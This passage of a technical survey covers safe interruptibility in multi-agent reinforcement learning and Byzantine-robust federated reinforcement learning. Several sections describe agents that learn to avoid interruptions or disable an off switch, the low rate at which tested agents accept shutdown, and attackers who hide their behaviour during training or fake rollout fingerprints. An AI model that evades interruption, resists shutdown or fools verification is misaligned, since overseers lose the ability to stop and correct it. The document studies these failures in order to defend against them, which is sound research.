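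Giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent does not solve this. Such an algorithm corrects for interruptions of the agent's own actions, but nobody interrupted Bob's car, so it treats Adam's braking as part of how the road behaves. The single-agent theorems assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action. Here it also depends on the other car's behavior, which changes as that car learns.

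The original definition does not apply here either. It refers to an optimal policy, but which policy is optimal for Bob's car depends on how Adam's car drives. A Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, is not a reliable substitute, because learning algorithms do not always reach one even in simple games.

### Two conditions on learning

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that interruptions leave the learning process unchanged, wherever it leads. Let there be $m$ agents, and let $\theta_t$ be the probability that an agent obeys when an operator interrupts it at step $t$. Learning is *dynamically safely interruptible* if it meets two conditions for every pattern of interruptions and every interruption policy:

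1. Exploration never stops. Some sequence $\theta_t$ rises to 1, so that the agents eventually obey almost every time, and yet the agents still take every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Updates do not depend on interruptions. For each agent $i$,

$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big)=P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\big).$$

The second condition means that, given the state, the recorded action and every agent's current Q-values, the distribution of the next Q-values does not depend on the chance of interruption. Interruptions can change which experiences the agents have, but not what they learn from a given experience.

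The conditions must hold for any pattern of interruptions, which is what El Mhamdi and colleagues mean by resilience to Byzantine operators. Adam might brake out of caution or to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. A Byzantine operator can override actions in the worst possible way but, unlike a Byzantine worker, cannot falsify what the learning algorithm computes. Agents that share false updates are a separate problem. The definition allows all $m$ operators to be malicious, but it also lets the agents sometimes ignore their operators.

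Like the guarantees for aggregation rules, the second condition concerns a single step. An agent that never changed its Q-values would satisfy it and learn nothing. A referee for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper and published its reviews, asked whether either definition of safety implies the other. Neither implies the other. The agent that never learns meets the new definition but not the old one. An agent whose updates depend on interruptions only for the first thousand steps fails the new definition but can still meet the old one, which concerns only the long run.

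### Why agents must sometimes ignore the operator

If the agents always obeyed, operators could prevent them from ever trying some actions by interrupting them at every step. In the worst case, the operators interrupt every agent at every step, and the agents try a particular combination of actions only when all of them ignore the interruption and explore at the same time. The probability of this is proportional to $\varepsilon^m(1-\theta)^m$.

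For the $n$-th visit to a state, suitable schedules are

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{n^{1/2m}},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{n^{1/2m}},$$

with constants $c$ and $c'$ between 0 and 1. The probability then falls like $1/n$. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ has no limit, so the agents try every combination infinitely often. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the exponent as $1/m$ instead of $1/2m$, but the probability then falls like $1/n^2$, whose sum is finite, so the agents could stop trying some combinations for good. With $1/2m$, the formula for one agent matches the square root that Orseau and Armstrong use.

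El Mhamdi and colleagues also give a schedule based on the total number of steps $t$, with $\varepsilon=c/\log t$ and $\theta=1-c'/\log t$. The table shows how long it takes with $c'=1$ until an agent obeys 90% or 99% of the time:

| Schedule | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, visits to the state | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two agents, visits to the state | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Five agents, visits to the state | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
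| Logarithmic, total steps | 22,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

A car that ignores a third of Adam's attempts to brake is unsafe, whatever it learns. Operators could set $c'=0.01$ so that the agents disobey at most 1% of the time from the first visit, but with two agents this makes joint exploration 10,000 times rarer than with $c'=1$. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that these schedules are for operators who try to interrupt every agent at every step, and that a faster schedule may be enough in practice.

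### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

The second condition depends on the update rule. SARSA, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

If an operator overrides that next action, the override enters the estimate.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with $\gamma=0.5$. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to a second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an operator interrupts at least half the time and forces it to take an action that pays 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2, since the agent can earn 1 at every step, while staying forever is worth 1.8.

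Q-learning uses the best action in the second state, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so its estimate of the value of moving reaches 2 and the agent learns to move. SARSA averages over the actions taken, including the forced ones. Its estimate for moving is no more than 1.75, so the agent learns to stay where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong repair SARSA by making the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator forces a different one. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule *neutral* if neither the update nor the experience it uses depends on $\theta$, given the state, the actions of all agents and the Q-values. Q-learning and the repaired SARSA are neutral, but ordinary SARSA is not.

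Researchers had often attributed the difference to SARSA being on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it follows, and Q-learning being off-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not predict which algorithms ignore interruptions. SARSA can ignore them and stay on-policy if it samples the next action from the agent's own policy. Methods that score a whole policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, do adapt to interruptions and may favour policies that hide from oversight, disable an off switch or avoid actions that trigger an override.

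Langlois and Everitt extend the result for Q-learning to any case where the action carried out differs from the action chosen. A drawback is that an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. If a robot's arm jams whenever the robot takes a certain route, Q-learning still values the route as if the arm worked.

### Agents that see every action

A *joint-action learner* observes what every agent did and keeps a Q-value for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one Q-value for following closely when Adam's car brakes and another for following closely when it doesn't.

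El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners with a neutral rule are dynamically safely interruptible if exploration follows a suitable schedule. The next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and the actions of all agents. An interruption can change these actions, but a joint-action learner observes the change and updates the entry for the new combination of actions. It therefore learns the same thing about a given combination whether the agents chose it or an operator forced it.

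The tables quickly become too large. With ten agents and five actions each, a table needs 9,765,625 entries per state, whereas an agent that tracks only its own actions needs five.

The theorem also covers Q-values but not every way of using them. To choose its action, Bob's car must predict what Adam's car will do. If it bases the prediction on past behaviour, it learns that Adam brakes less when it follows closely, which brings back the original problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the second condition should then apply to every quantity the policy uses. They suggest rules such as minimax Q-learning for agents with conflicting interests, but these require each agent to know the others' Q-values.

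### Agents that see only their own actions

An *independent learner* keeps Q-values only for its own actions. This is faster, and it is the only option when an agent cannot see what the others do. But if the others' behaviour changes the reward for an action, the agent can only treat the difference as chance.

To show that Q-learning then fails the second condition, El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game with one state. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Operators try to interrupt both agents at every step, forcing A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose that B currently prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns a reward only if B ignores the interruption, explores, and happens to pick 0. The probability of this is

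$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it is 10% without interruptions and 1% when $\theta=0.9$. A's update therefore depends on how often an operator interrupts B.

Suppose $\theta$ stays at 0.9 and exploration has almost stopped. The operators then make A play 0 and B play 1 at least 90% of the time. Each agent adapts to the other's interrupted behavior, so A learns to prefer 1 and B learns to prefer 0. If the interruptions then stop, A plays 1, B plays 0, and neither earns anything until they relearn. Without interruptions, this pair of choices could not last, because either agent could gain by switching.

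### Discarding interrupted steps

For the repair, El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every agent receives a signal after each step indicating whether an operator interrupted any of them. All agents discard the interrupted steps and learn only from the rest. In the matching game, A never learns from B's forced moves. On the road, Bob's car discards the steps in which Adam brakes, so keeping a wide gap no longer looks slow.

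Discarding data can itself mislead an agent. If operators marked a step as interrupted whenever a car ended up in a ditch, the remaining data would contain no ditches, and the cars would learn that driving off the road is impossible. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an interruption can depend on the current state but not on the outcome of the step. In the remaining data, each action then leads to each outcome as often as it would without interruptions. They use this to prove that independent learners with a neutral rule are dynamically safely interruptible after pruning.

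In a real car, this depends on how long a step lasts. If a step lasts a second and Adam brakes half a second after the car starts to skid, he is reacting to the outcome. Pruning would then remove many of the skids and make the road look safer than it is.

Pruning also wastes more steps as the number of agents grows. If operators independently interrupt each agent 5% of the time, 10 agents can use 60% of the steps, but 100 agents can use only 0.6%. A NIPS referee called the mechanism "overly strong" and asked whether agents could share a model of the interruptions instead.

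### Limits of the guarantee

The repair also depends on a reliable signal. Suppose that agent B obeys 90% of interruptions in the matching game, and that one in ten of those goes unreported. For every 100 steps in which A plays freely and is not reported as interrupted, B acts freely in 10 and under an unreported interruption in 9. A keeps these 19 steps, and almost half of them are still contaminated. Another referee observed that cars of different makes may not exchange signals at all unless a common standard requires it. A car that falsely reported an interruption at every step could stop all the others from learning.

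Even with perfect signals, the definition does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two robots in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. If a malicious operator keeps forcing both to the left, joint-action learners get more practice at passing on that side, so they may settle on it. The operator has then influenced the outcome, even though each update meets the second condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias. It is harmless when both equilibria are equally good, but an operator could use it to favour a worse one.

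The proofs also assume a finite table of Q-values and agents that know the state with certainty. In a table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network estimates all Q-values with the same parameters, so extra training on the states that operators force agents into can change its estimates for other states. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest training the network more often on experiences from long after the last interruption, but they did not test this or any of their other methods.

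*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers corrigibility, the broader requirement that an agent accept shutdown and correction. It proves that no agent that simply maximises one discounted reward can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment where agents see only part of the state. It proposes ranking several rewards instead, so that the agent considers the task only after the safety requirements. The impossibility result is consistent with the theorems on interruptions, which require much less.

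### Later tests and extensions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested interruptions on single agents that used neural networks. The agent walks through a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. On the way, it must cross a cell where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the run ends. It can disable this interruption by taking a longer path to press a button.

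A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts for tabular Q-learning. Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow to credit each result to the action carried out instead of the one the agent had chosen. Otherwise, it would have learned that walking toward the goal sometimes leaves the agent stuck. The result supports the theory beyond tabular learning, but only for one agent in a very simple world.

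*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different fix for a single agent. When an operator interrupts a robot, its learning algorithm continues in a simulation, where it still earns rewards, so the interruption doesn't appear to reduce them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes the rewards. Whether the agent accepts or rejects a shutdown, it receives the total reward it predicts for rejecting, plus a bonus if it accepts. In a grid test with one agent, agents trained with the other methods accepted shutdown less than 10% of the time.

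An agent with memory may also behave differently after an interruption even if its training was unaffected. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) pairs each interrupted flight of a simulated drone with an uninterrupted one that starts under the same conditions. In a third flight, the drone follows the uninterrupted path but receives the interrupted drone's memory when its own policy takes over again. This separates the effect of a disturbed memory from the effect of being in a different place.

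*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) determines when two agents that are uncertain about the game they are playing will let a human intervene. It analyzes their strategies using game theory and leaves the effect of learning to future work, so it does not test whether one agent learns from another's interruptions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly for current AI agents. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. The paper advises developers to keep those controls outside the agent's reasoning. Adam's brakes would meet this standard because Bob's car never tampered with them.

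## Reinforcement learning with Byzantine agents

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents each act in their own copy of an environment and send updates to a server, which combines the updates into a single policy or table of Q-values. Unlike the Byzantine operators in the previous section, a Byzantine agent can falsify the updates it sends. The server can apply the aggregation rules from earlier sections to these updates as it would to any other vectors, but the theorems about training do not carry over directly.

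### When the policy collects the data

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to raise its average total reward $J(\theta)$. An agent runs the policy, records the trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, and adds up the discounted reward $R(\tau)$. The gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $p(\tau\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the policy. The agent estimates this average from a batch of runs, and the server takes a step along the gradient, since the aim is now to climb.

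Suppose each run consists of one choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2, and the policy picks the better one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward is $1+p$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=0$, the agents try both actions equally often and the gradient is 0.25. If an attacker pushes $\theta$ down to −5, the honest agents try the better action only about once in 150 runs, and the gradient falls to 0.0066. The attack therefore also removes most of the evidence that the policy is bad, whereas a bad model in supervised learning leaves the honest workers' data unchanged.

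The policy at −5 earns 1.007 instead of nearly 2, yet it meets a theorem's guarantee of a gradient below 0.01.

The gradient estimates are also very noisy. At $\theta=0$, the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.75, three times the true gradient. At $\theta=-5$, the standard deviation is 24 times the true gradient. With 11 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, Krum's noise condition would require about 630 runs per batch at $\theta=0$ and about 42,000 at $\theta=-5$.

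Successive steps within a run depend on one another too. A robot in a corridor will probably still be there a step later, so 1,000 consecutive steps contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Policy gradient proofs avoid this problem by treating each run as one independent sample, but Q-learning updates its table from single steps.

### A filter for policy gradients

In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed FedPG-BR, which they describe as the first federated reinforcement learning method to tolerate Byzantine agents with a convergence guarantee. It allows any share $\alpha$ of Byzantine agents below one half and assumes a trusted server.

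The filter relies on a limit $\sigma$ on how far the gradient from any single run can be from the true gradient. Two honest batch averages are therefore never more than $2\sigma$ apart, and with large batches they are usually much closer. The server applies the filter with a radius $r$:

1. It finds every vector that has more than half of all the vectors within distance $r$.
2. Among these, it takes the one nearest to their average as the centre.
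3. It averages all the vectors within distance $r$ of the centre.

The server starts with a radius $r$ proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the number of runs in a batch. With ten agents and 1,000 runs each, the theorem allows a radius of about $\sigma/3$. If fewer than $(1-\alpha)n$ of the $n$ vectors remain, the server starts again with $r=2\sigma$.

The server can still discard an honest gradient under this fallback, although Fan and colleagues write that it never does. The server counts all remaining vectors, including Byzantine ones. With three Byzantine agents out of ten, one honest gradient may fall outside the small radius while a Byzantine copy of another honest gradient brings the count to the required seven. The mistake is minor, since honest gradients rarely lie so far apart and losing one does little harm.

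To save runs, the server then takes several small steps by itself. Let $\mu$ be the combined gradient at the policy $\theta_0$ that the agents used. At each later policy $\theta_j$, the server makes a run $\tau$ of its own and computes

$$v=g(\tau\mid\theta_j)-\omega\,g(\tau\mid\theta_0)+\mu,\qquad \omega=\frac{p(\tau\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau\mid\theta_j)},$$

where $g$ is the gradient estimate from one run. The first two terms estimate how much the gradient has changed since the agents measured it, and much of their noise cancels because they come from the same run. The importance weight $\omega$ corrects for the fact that the run came from the new policy, not the old one.

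Importance weights can become huge. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the new one takes it with probability 0.2, each such step multiplies the weight by 2.5, so ten of them multiply it by more than 9,500. The theorem assumes that the variance of the weights is bounded. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, object that nobody can verify this in practice. They also object that the server's own runs could compromise privacy. A server that can make such runs also has trusted data, but the argument for the limit of one half assumes that it has none.

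Up to constants and factors that depend on $1-\alpha$, the expected squared length of the final gradient after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{T B^{1/3}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nB}+\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{B},$$

where $V$ is a logarithmic factor. Recruiting more agents reduces the second term but not the third, which is the price of the Byzantine agents. Larger batches reduce both. This is consistent with the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues for servers without memory, since such a server can only limit the damage if each message becomes less noisy.

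Fan and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them Byzantine, on balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a simulated animal run (HalfCheetah). The Byzantine agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or multiplied their gradients by −2.5. On HalfCheetah, federations using plain averaging did worse than one honest agent alone, and random actions stopped them from learning at all. FedPG-BR did about as well as with ten honest agents, and only slightly worse against attackers who knew the filter and tried to place their vectors just inside it.

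### Policy gradients without a server

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hard limit $\sigma$ with a limit on the variance. In occasional rounds of ByzPG, the version with a server, all agents compute gradients on large batches, and the server combines these gradients with a robust rule. In the other rounds, the server updates the old estimate using a few runs of its own. Jordan and colleagues leave the agents out of these rounds because their analysis suggests that the bias from filtering would outweigh the benefit of more data.

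DecByzPG removes the server. Each agent combines everyone's gradients, updates its own policy, and then runs averaging agreement with the others, a procedure El-Mhamdi and colleagues developed for collaborative learning. The number of message exchanges needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. The agents use a shared random seed to agree on which rounds have large batches.

This version requires that fewer than a quarter of the agents be Byzantine and that the network be synchronous, with every agent able to reach every other. The set of Byzantine agents may change from round to round, but a Byzantine agent may not alter its stored policy, because it would then start from a corrupted policy if it became honest again. The guarantee covers a large group of honest agents, but not necessarily all of them.

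The table compares how many runs each agent needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the first three methods, $\varepsilon$ is the length of the final gradient. For Res-NHARPG, the method of Ganesh and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward, and $\lambda$ is the aggregation rule's resilient-averaging constant.

| Method | Byzantine share | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
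| FedPG-BR | below 1/2 | $\varepsilon^{-10/3}\big(n^{-2/3}+\alpha^{4/3}\big)$ |
| ByzPG | below 1/2 | $\varepsilon^{-3}\big(n^{-1}+\sqrt{\alpha/n}\big)$ |
| DecByzPG | below 1/4 | $\varepsilon^{-4}\big(\alpha^{3/2}+\sqrt\alpha/n\big)+\varepsilon^{-3}\big(n^{-1}+\sqrt{\alpha/n}\big)$ |
| Res-NHARPG | below 1/2 | $\varepsilon^{-2}\big(n^{-1}+\lambda^2\big)$ |

Halving the gradient takes about ten times as many runs with FedPG-BR and eight times as many with ByzPG. With DecByzPG, it takes 16 times as many at high accuracy if the share of Byzantine agents is constant. An agent that runs the same method alone needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ runs, so halving the gradient takes eight times as many. At high accuracy, DecByzPG's guarantee therefore gives an agent no reason to join the others.

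In experiments with 3 Byzantine agents out of 13, DecByzPG learned faster than a single honest agent on CartPole and LunarLander, and nearly as fast as a federation without attackers. The attackers acted at random, sent large noise, or chose their gradients to bring the average close to zero. Random actions hardly affected plain averaging on CartPole but ruined it on LunarLander, so withstanding them on an easy task is weak evidence that a defence works.

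### Guarantees about the reward itself

Ganesh and colleagues bound the shortfall in reward, not just the gradient. Each agent keeps a running average of its gradients and corrects it for the movement of the policy:

$$d_t=(1-\eta_t)\big(d_{t-1}+H_t(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})\big)+\eta_t g_t,\qquad \eta_t=\frac1t.$$

This is worker momentum with a remedy for old gradients. The matrix $H_t$ estimates the curvature of $J$ at a random point between the last two policies, so the correction is right on average and needs no importance weights. The server combines the vectors $d_t$ with any resilient averaging rule and takes a step of preset length in the resulting direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the final policy satisfies

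$$J^\star-J(\theta_T)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt T}\Big),$$

where $J^\star$ is the best possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how well the chosen type of policy can represent a good one.

The bound can guarantee a good policy because it assumes that there are no plateaus. It requires the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the agent's choices, to stay above a fixed positive number in every direction. In the two-action example, this information equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0066 at $\theta=-5$ and tends to zero as $\theta$ falls further, so the theorem does not cover this example.

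The assumption also fails for many neural networks. Doubling the incoming weights of a rectified linear neuron and halving its outgoing ones does not change the policy, so the information in that direction is zero. Ganesh and colleagues cite certain policies with normally distributed actions as a case where the assumption holds.

They call subset search and the trimmed mean optimal up to logarithmic factors, though for the trimmed mean this treats the number of parameters as a constant. With 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, and a policy with at least 360 parameters, the bracket $1/n+\lambda^2$ is 0.06 for subset search, 4.3 for Krum and 4.5 for the trimmed mean, compared with 1 for an honest agent learning alone. Only subset search therefore has a better guarantee here than learning alone, but it has to examine about $1.7\times10^{13}$ subsets in every round. Even with subset search, $n$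 agents learn $n$ times as fast only if fewer than about $\sqrt n$ of them are Byzantine. For 10,000 agents, that limit is 100, or 1%.

In tests with ten agents, three of them Byzantine, all six rules reached the top score on CartPole within 1,000 runs. On a harder balancing task, only subset search always reached the top score. Byzantine agents that took random actions were harder to filter out than those that sent forged vectors, because their gradients were correctly computed from the wrong behaviour, as in data poisoning.

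### An attack on direction and a defence by vote

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces the Normalized attack, which maximises the angle between the combined updates with and without the attack. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible. The Normalized attack greatly disrupted existing robust methods.

Their defence trains several policies, each on the updates of a different group of agents. The policies vote on each action, or the system takes the geometric median of their outputs if actions are continuous. If the groups do not overlap, one Byzantine agent can corrupt at most one policy. Suppose 30 agents form ten groups and, without attackers, eight policies would vote to brake and two to accelerate. Two Byzantine agents can change the vote to 6–4 at worst, so the car still brakes, but three can force a tie.

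This guarantee needs no assumption about gradients or smoothness, so it covers deep networks. But it applies only to one action in one state, and it does not show that the action is good. A policy trained by three agents also learns from only a tenth of the data.

### Combining Q-values

Q-learning has no bad stationary points when the Q-values form a table. The Bellman operator replaces each entry $Q(s,a)$ with the average of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ over the possible rewards and next states. If two tables differ by at most 1 in every entry, they differ by at most $\gamma$ after the replacement. Because $\gamma<1$, repeating the replacement leads from any table to the same correct table $Q^\star$.

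Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, use this in a method that works in epochs:

1. The server sends the current table $Q_k$, which the agents keep fixed for the whole epoch.
2. For every state and action, each agent averages $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$ over all its samples and sends the result.
3. The server combines the agents' values for each entry with a robust rule and moves $Q_k$ part of the way toward them.

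In ordinary federated Q-learning, agents update their own tables many times between messages, and the tables drift apart. Here the honest agents all estimate the same numbers, and their estimates get closer together as the epoch gets longer. As with worker momentum, this narrower spread limits the harm forged values can do.

Suppose that every combined value is within $W$ of the correct one, and let $e_k$ be the largest error in the table. With a step size $\eta$,

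$$e_{k+1}\le\big(1-\eta(1-\gamma)\big)e_k+\eta W,$$

so the error settles at no more than $W/(1-\gamma)$. An attack early in training fades instead of trapping the table. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $W=0.001$, the error in the table is at most 0.01. By a standard result, an agent that acts on a table with error $e$ loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward, which is 0.2 here.

In the first method, each agent can sample the outcome of every action in every state, as with a simulator. The server uses bucketing with the median. Maity and Mitra's setup allows any share of adversaries below one half, but a condition on the number of buckets requires the share to be below 1/16. In their test, with 50 table entries, the condition would require about 1,300 agents even without adversaries. They used at most 1,000 agents, 10% of them adversarial, and the method still worked, so the condition is probably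 stricter than necessary.

### How honest data wear down an attack

In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026), Maity and Mitra replace the simulator with agents that see one state and one action at a time. The server uses a version of the trimmed mean. Let $T$ be the number of samples per agent, $\bar R$ the largest reward, and $\lambda_{\min}$ the frequency with which agents visit the rarest combination of state and action. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the error in the final table is at most of order

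$$\frac{\bar R}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}\,nT}}+\frac{\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}\,T}}\right).$$

A further term of order $1/(nT)$ accounts for the starting table and soon becomes negligible.

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, which falls as agents join. The second is the adversaries' effect. Adding agents does not reduce it if the adversarial share stays the same, but it approaches zero as the honest agents collect more data, halving each time they all quadruple the amount.

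The earlier method's bound had $\sqrt\alpha$ in place of $\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. With 1% adversaries, the newer bound reduces this factor from 0.1 to 0.02. With 1,000 agents, the adversaries' term exceeds the noise term at about 15 adversaries, compared with one under the earlier bound.

The number of messages is also small. The agents communicate only once per epoch, and the number of epochs grows like $\log(nT)/(1-\gamma)$.

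To show that some effect of this kind is unavoidable, Maity and Mitra consider an environment with one state and one action, where learning $Q^\star$ amounts to estimating the average reward. An agent's average over $T$ rewards has a standard deviation of order $\bar R/\sqrt T$. If the true average moves by $\alpha$ times that amount, only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the agents' reports has to change for the two situations to look alike, and the adversaries can supply those reports. In one of the two situations, any method is therefore wrong by at least order

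$$\frac{\alpha\bar R}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$$

with a probability of at least one quarter. This holds even if the server sees every reward.

The two bounds, which Maity and Mitra describe as nearly matching, agree in $\alpha$ and $T$ up to logarithmic factors but differ in the discount factor $\gamma$. The ratio between them contains $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The lower bound also lacks $\lambda_{\min}$, which Maity and Mitra conjecture belongs there.

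### Exploration, coverage and correlated steps

The agents in this theorem explore with fixed behaviour policies that try every action in every state, so the attacker can corrupt the table but cannot steer the honest agents away from informative actions, as happens in the two-action example. The theorem does not cover the many practical systems that explore with the policy they are learning.

An honest agent that never reaches some state reports 0 for it, and the server cannot distinguish this from a false report. The theorem therefore requires long epochs. If 2,000 agents evenly visit an environment with 100 states and 50 actions over 30 epochs, each agent would need about 600 million steps.

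Maity and Mitra relax the requirement that every agent visit every combination of state and action. They require only that, for each combination, adversaries be a limited minority of the agents that can visit it. The adversaries' share of all agents may be misleading. Ten adversaries among 1,000 agents are 1%, but if only 15 agents can reach some remote state and all ten adversaries are among them, the server has no way to learn that state's value. The server also has to know which agents can reach which states, because otherwise the adversaries could all claim to have visited the rarest one.

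Because steps are correlated, the proof assumes that the algorithm keeps only every $\tau$-th step, with $\tau$ large enough for the samples to be almost independent. This multiplies both error terms by $\sqrt\tau$. In a test with six states and 8,400 steps per agent, the theory gave $\tau=140$. Keeping every step, which the proof does not cover, gave an error of 0.02, while keeping one in 140 left only 60 samples per agent and gave an error of 5.0.

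In other tests, 5 of 2,000 agents sent extreme values, the honest average reversed, or the honest average shifted by one standard deviation. The robust rule had about the same small error under every attack, while two such agents were enough to ruin plain averaging. But five agents in 2,000 can hardly move a robust rule with a shift small enough to hide among honest values, so the tests against extreme values, with up to 20% adversaries, are better evidence of the rule's tolerance.

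### A Byzantine agent in a shared environment

So far, each agent has acted in its own copy of the environment, so a Byzantine agent can do no more harm once the server ignores its messages. When all agents share an environment, a Byzantine agent can also do harm through its actions. For example, a Byzantine car can block a road. The honest cars then truthfully report that the road is slow, and discarding the Byzantine car's messages does not clear it.

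*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that follows a central plan, which assigns an action to each agent at every step. An unknown but fixed group of compromised agents sees the plan and may replace its own actions. The team observes its plan, the reward and the next state, but not the actions carried out. The setting resembles the interruptions in the previous section, except that no signal marks the interrupted steps, so the team cannot discard them. Sun and Wang also intend the setting to cover teams of AI agents in which malicious text has hijacked one member.

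The aim is a policy with a high *security value*, the average reward it earns when the compromised agents behave in the worst possible way. The best policy depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose the team earns 1 if two agents choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and one agent is compromised. If the attacker sees the plan before acting, it can always choose the other side, so the security value is 0. If it must act without seeing the plan, the honest agent can choose at random, and the team earns 0.5 on average. Sun and Wang prove that a policy without randomness is enough against an attacker that sees the plan, but the team may need randomness against one that does not.

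An attacker can also behave well during training to keep the team from learning which plan is secure. Suppose plan X always gives a reward of 0.6, while plan Y gives 1 as long as everyone follows it. In one world, Y gives 1 whatever the compromised agent does. In another, Y gives 0 if that agent deviates. If the agent never deviates during training, the team sees the same rewards in both worlds. The best plan is Y in the first world and X in the second. Even if the team chooses between the plans at random, it falls short of the best security value by at least 0.24 per episode in one of the worlds, however long it trains.

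Sun and Wang prove a general version of this result. They define *security regret* as the total gap between the best security value and that of the policies the team used, and show that it can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own learning method keeps it, on average, below

$$\tilde O\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K]$$

for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $D_K$ measures how much milder the actual attack was than the worst one. If the attacker always does its worst, $D_K$ is zero and the average regret per episode vanishes. If it holds back, the team earns more during training but learns less about the danger.

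The method never identifies the compromised agents. It requires a procedure that approximately solves a hard decision problem in every episode. As with joint-action learners, $A$ grows exponentially with team size.

### Verifying rollouts instead of combining them

Most of the work in reinforcement learning of language models is generating rollouts, which are complete answers to prompts. A central machine can then compute the gradients from them. Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised training systems, took this approach in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) to train a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from machines that anyone could contribute.

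Its system checks rollouts before using them. A machine sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations along with each answer. A validator feeds the finished answer through the same model and compares the fingerprints. A model generates text one token at a time but can process existing text in parallel, so checking is much faster than generating. This avoids the main drawback of replication, where each check takes as much work as the original computation.

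Reliable verification still works when half or more of the machines are Byzantine, whereas aggregation fails. If 90% of the machines cheated, the validator would reject their rollouts and training would only slow down. But it is hard to guard against every way of cheating. A machine might write the answer with a smaller model and then run the correct model over it to produce a valid fingerprint, so the system also checks whether the tokens look like samples from the correct model. It assigns the problems too, so that machines can't pick easy ones.

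This works because a validator can recompute everything that matters, including the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer. It cannot, however, recompute what happened to a robot in a warehouse or whether a person liked an answer.

### Dishonest raters

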